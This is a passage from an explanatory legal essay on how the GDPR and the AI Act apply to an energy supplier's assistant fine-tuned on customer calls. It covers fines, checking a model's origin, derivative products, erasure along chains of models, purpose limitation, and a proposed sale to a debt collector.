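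The supplier would have to prove the model anonymous for every caller. Even if it did, authorities could still act against the collection, the training and the anonymisation. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and take into account what it gained from the breach. If the assistant saves the supplier €3 million a year, a €500,000 fine would take only two months' savings, so the authority would have to impose a much larger fine to remove the profit.

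It is less certain that an authority could order the supplier to delete the anonymous model. For this scenario, the EDPB refers back to its general list of measures, which includes erasing a model. But Article 58(2)(g) lets authorities order the erasure of personal data, and an anonymous model contains none. A company would therefore have good grounds to challenge such an order.

The supplier might therefore keep the model, as the objection says. Still, one reason to treat anonymous models differently is that callers are safer if a model cannot repeat what they said. If an authority treated anonymous models the same as models that leak personal data, a company that had already broken the law would have less reason to protect callers. Treating them differently works only if fines take away the company's profit from breaking the law.

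### Checking where a model came from

The energy supplier fine-tuned a general model that someone else had built, so it also has to consider how the developer trained that model. The EDPB expects a company that deploys a model containing personal data to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The company should check where the data came from, for instance whether they leaked in a security breach, and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to declare that they comply with data-protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

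Kammeradvokaten, the Danish state's legal adviser, worked through such a check for public authorities that wanted to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025) concludes that courts would most likely hold that these models contain personal data. The lawyers found no decision by a court or regulator on how thorough the check has to be.

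Several points favoured Copilot. The authorities did not intend to use it to look people up, OpenAI had filtered its training data to reduce personal information, and Microsoft had answered detailed questions and promised in its contract to comply with the GDPR. The only published decision against the models was the Italian one on ChatGPT, which a court has since annulled. But OpenAI had collected an enormous amount of data, and the authorities knew little about how. The lawyers considered the planned uses lawful but warned that a court might disagree. They advised the authorities to plan how they could stop using Copilot within a reasonable time.

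Kammeradvokaten also argues that nobody could use large language models in practice if every user had to verify the developer's original data collection. This is convincing for a model trained on billions of web pages, but much less so for one fine-tuned on 6,000 calls, because the seller can produce the consent records and the buyer can check a sample in an afternoon.

An organisation can sometimes use data that it knows were obtained unlawfully. The memo describes two decisions by the Danish regulator. In 2018 it told the tax authority to delete information that prosecutors had gathered in breach of procedural law and passed on. In 2024 it allowed the municipality of Helsingør to use material that a father had obtained by illegal eavesdropping, because the municipality needed to find out whether his child required help. The regulator considered who had obtained the information, how, and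 which interests were at stake. On the last of these, a supplier's interest in shorter telephone queues is not comparable to a child's welfare.

### Five products from the same calls

Besides fine-tuning a complete model on its 6,000 calls, the energy supplier can use them to train a small set of add-on weights, which software loads on top of the unchanged original. It can build a searchable index that stores a vector for each transcript passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. A search for "kidney treatment" then also finds "the machine that Dad needs at night". The supplier can generate synthetic conversations, which are invented dialogues that resemble real ones. It can also distil its assistant by training a second, usually smaller model to imitate the assistant's answers to many questions.

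Creating any of these from identifiable calls is processing, so it needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose. The table shows what applies to the finished product.

| Product | Do personal data remain? | Does purpose limitation apply? | If the customer withdraws consent or asks for erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | Possibly | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Retrain from the original model without her call if her data may remain |
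| Add-on weights | Possibly | Yes, unless the weights are anonymous | Delete and retrain the add-on; the original model can stay |
| Searchable index | Almost certainly | Yes | Delete her passages and their vectors |
| Synthetic conversations | Possibly, if software works from real calls; hardly ever, if staff invent them | Yes, unless the dialogues are anonymous | Delete dialogues that still relate to her |
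| Distilled model | Less likely, but possible | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Test it separately and replace it if her data may remain |

The index is the easiest to correct, because the supplier can find the customer's passages by their call number and delete them in minutes. It must also delete the vectors, or a search for home dialysis could still lead to her call number after the text has gone. The index also needs its own permission. In January the customer agreed that the supplier could use her call to train software, but that agreement does not cover a database from which the software shows her words, word for word, to any agent who searches it.

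Add-on weights can memorise details just as a complete model can, but they are easier to replace. If the supplier keeps them in a separate file, it can delete that file and go on using the general model while it trains a new add-on. It can't do this if it has merged the add-on into the main weights and kept only the merged version.

Synthetic conversations are safe only if the software changes enough of the original details. Suppose it rewrites the customer's call with a new name and town, but keeps the facts that she has lost her job, that her father uses a dialysis machine at home, and that she accepts a payment plan. Anyone who knows the customer would still recognise her. The supplier would do better to give the software a list of common questions, such as when the night tariff starts, and let it invent the callers.

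A distilled model never trains on the calls themselves, so personal data can reach it only through the first model's output. If the supplier generates 200,000 answers and one in 10,000 contains a real caller's details, about 20 answers will contain such details. The supplier can search for these leaks and remove them before training the second model. This is harder if the second model also trains on the first model's probabilities for each word, because those may carry traces of personal data that a text search would miss.

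The date of distillation also matters. The customer withdrew her consent on 12 May. If the supplier distilled the March model in April, the distillation was lawful to the extent that her consent covered it, and the supplier only has to find out whether the new model contains her data. If it distils the March model in June, it may be using her data for training after her withdrawal, even though it has deleted the transcript. It should wait for a model trained without her call and distil that.

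### Models further down the chain

Other companies can adapt the supplier's model and pass on their own versions. CNIL's *Open source AI project* explains that if a model was trained on personal data, a second model built from it is likely to contain those data too, and so is a third built from the second. Grasshoff and colleagues call such derivatives "models in the dark", because companies typically know only the businesses directly before and after them in the chain. This likelihood is a reason to test a derivative, but it does not prove that the derivative contains anyone's data.

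Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the supplier gives its model to three companies and each of them adapts it for four others, there are 16 models in all:

1 + 3 + (3 × 4) = 16

The supplier can notify the three companies it dealt with, but it may not know about the other twelve. Those twelve will learn of the erasure only if the three pass the notice on, and the customer is even less likely than the supplier to find them.

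CNIL has built a search tool called Genmod for openly published models. Someone who discovers that a model has memorised personal data can look up its ancestors and descendants, any of which may contain the same data. The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, so it would not show a private sale by the energy supplier. The supplier therefore needs a contract that requires each recipient to record further transfers and forward any notice of erasure.

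### Should a model be bound to its purpose?

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR restricts what a company may do with personal data. It does not mention models, and the GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data. If a model contains personal data, the rule covers storing, using and transferring the model. If the model is anonymous, the rule covers its training but not what anyone does with it afterwards. The rule is meant to protect the people whose data a company holds, and an anonymous model cannot reveal anything about them.

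The definition of personal data therefore determines how many models fall outside the rule. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, who warns of continuing attempts to revive the Commission's narrower definition. Korff also argues that the exceptions to purpose limitation in Article 10 of the AI Act weaken the principle where people need it most.

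*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes binding models to a purpose even when they contain no personal data. A company could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on an anonymised dataset would also have to prove why the data was originally collected and keep to that purpose.

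In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example, a university hospital trains a model to detect psychiatric disorders from voice recordings of patients who volunteered for research. The model is anonymous, so the hospital may sell it to an insurer, which applies it to people who call its hotline. The GDPR protects these callers when the insurer analyses their voices, but many will consent because they need insurance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the law should intervene earlier, because the insurer can assess any caller as soon as it has the model. The sale could also damage the trust of the patients, who gave their recordings to improve treatment.

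Before training, developers would have to assess how others might misuse the model. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model with a public authority, and they could publish its weights only with permission. The authority could instead require them to keep the model on their own servers and give others access to it there.

The proposal would fill a gap, but it would be hard to apply to general-purpose models. People wrote the web pages in a typical training set for many different reasons, and few had AI in mind, so a strict reading of the rule would prohibit most language models. A loose reading would let developers declare a purpose such as "assisting users", which excludes almost nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not settle how strict the rule should be. Their definition requires the original purpose, but elsewhere they accept any compatible purpose. They also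 criticise the GDPR's own compatibility test as insubstantial and arbitrary.

The rule could also block harmless reuse. For example, a water company might want to use the energy supplier's anonymous assistant to answer questions about meter readings, which would help its customers and harm nobody in the training data. Critics could add that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses directly. The AI Act already classifies risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, whichever model the insurer uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that rules on use depend on individuals to enforce them, and that individuals rarely know about a violation, find it hard to prove and seldom go to court.

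That reply is strongest for models that assess people, such as the one in the hospital example, and weakest for a model that explains tariffs. A narrower law could require registration and a fixed purpose only for models that infer people's health, creditworthiness or similar matters. The GDPR's current wording could not support such a law. In a 2025 talk on the proposal, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff still described the reuse of anonymised data and trained models as outside both the GDPR and the AI Act.

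### Selling the assistant to a debt collector

On 1 May, a debt-collection agency offers the energy supplier €200,000 for a copy of the March model. The agency wants to use the model to draft messages to people who owe money. The customer who lost her job is among the 6,000 callers in the training set. She withdraws her consent on 12 May, after the sale.

| Question | If the model contains personal data | If the model is anonymous |
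| --- | --- | --- |
| May the supplier sell it? | Not without new consent | Yes, as far as the GDPR is concerned |
| What must the agency check? | How the supplier obtained and used the calls | The evidence that the model is anonymous |
| What follows from the withdrawal? | The supplier must stop using her data, erase them and notify the agency | The supplier must delete her training data, but both companies may keep the model |
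| What would Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule require? | No sale for debt collection | No sale for debt collection |

If the model contains personal data, selling it discloses those data to another controller. The customer agreed to the training of software that drafts the supplier's own answers, so her agreement does not cover a sale. The supplier could not justify the sale under the compatibility test either, because the customer had asked for more time to pay and the model might reveal her job loss to a debt collection company.

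The agency would need to check the model's origin more carefully than would a Danish ministry that uses Copilot to summarise reports. Some of the 6,000 callers may owe money to the agency's clients, so a leak could harm those callers directly. The agency should ask for a sample of the recorded answers, the results of any extraction tests and the wording of the consent request, which would be reason enough not to buy the model.

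When the supplier erases the customer's data after the withdrawal, Article 19 requires it to notify the agency and, if she asks, to tell her who received the data. The agency is a controller in its own right, so she can also demand erasure from it directly. If the agency has since fine-tuned the model on its own calls, it may have to repeat the fine-tuning on a version trained without her data.

If the model is anonymous, the customer has no GDPR right to stop the sale, even if the supplier was already planning the sale in March. In that case, training the model for sale would have gone beyond her consent, and an authority could fine the supplier, but under the EDPB's third scenario the agency could still run the model. The people who receive its messages would have rights over their own data, but not over what the model had learned from other people's calls.

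The model may have learned from calls about payment plans which phrases persuade worried people to agree to an instalment. A debt collector could then use it to persuade debtors, even if the model contained no facts about the original callers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule addresses this kind of harm, which the GDPR's purpose limitation does not cover.

The supplier could prohibit debt collection and resale by contract, but the customer could not normally enforce that contract. CNIL recommends similar measures, such as restrictive licences, for openly published models, according to the legal news site LexBlog. For a buyer with an acceptable purpose, such as the water company, the supplier could keep the weights and answer the buyer's queries on its own servers. When the supplier replaced the March model in September, the water company would automatically use the new one.
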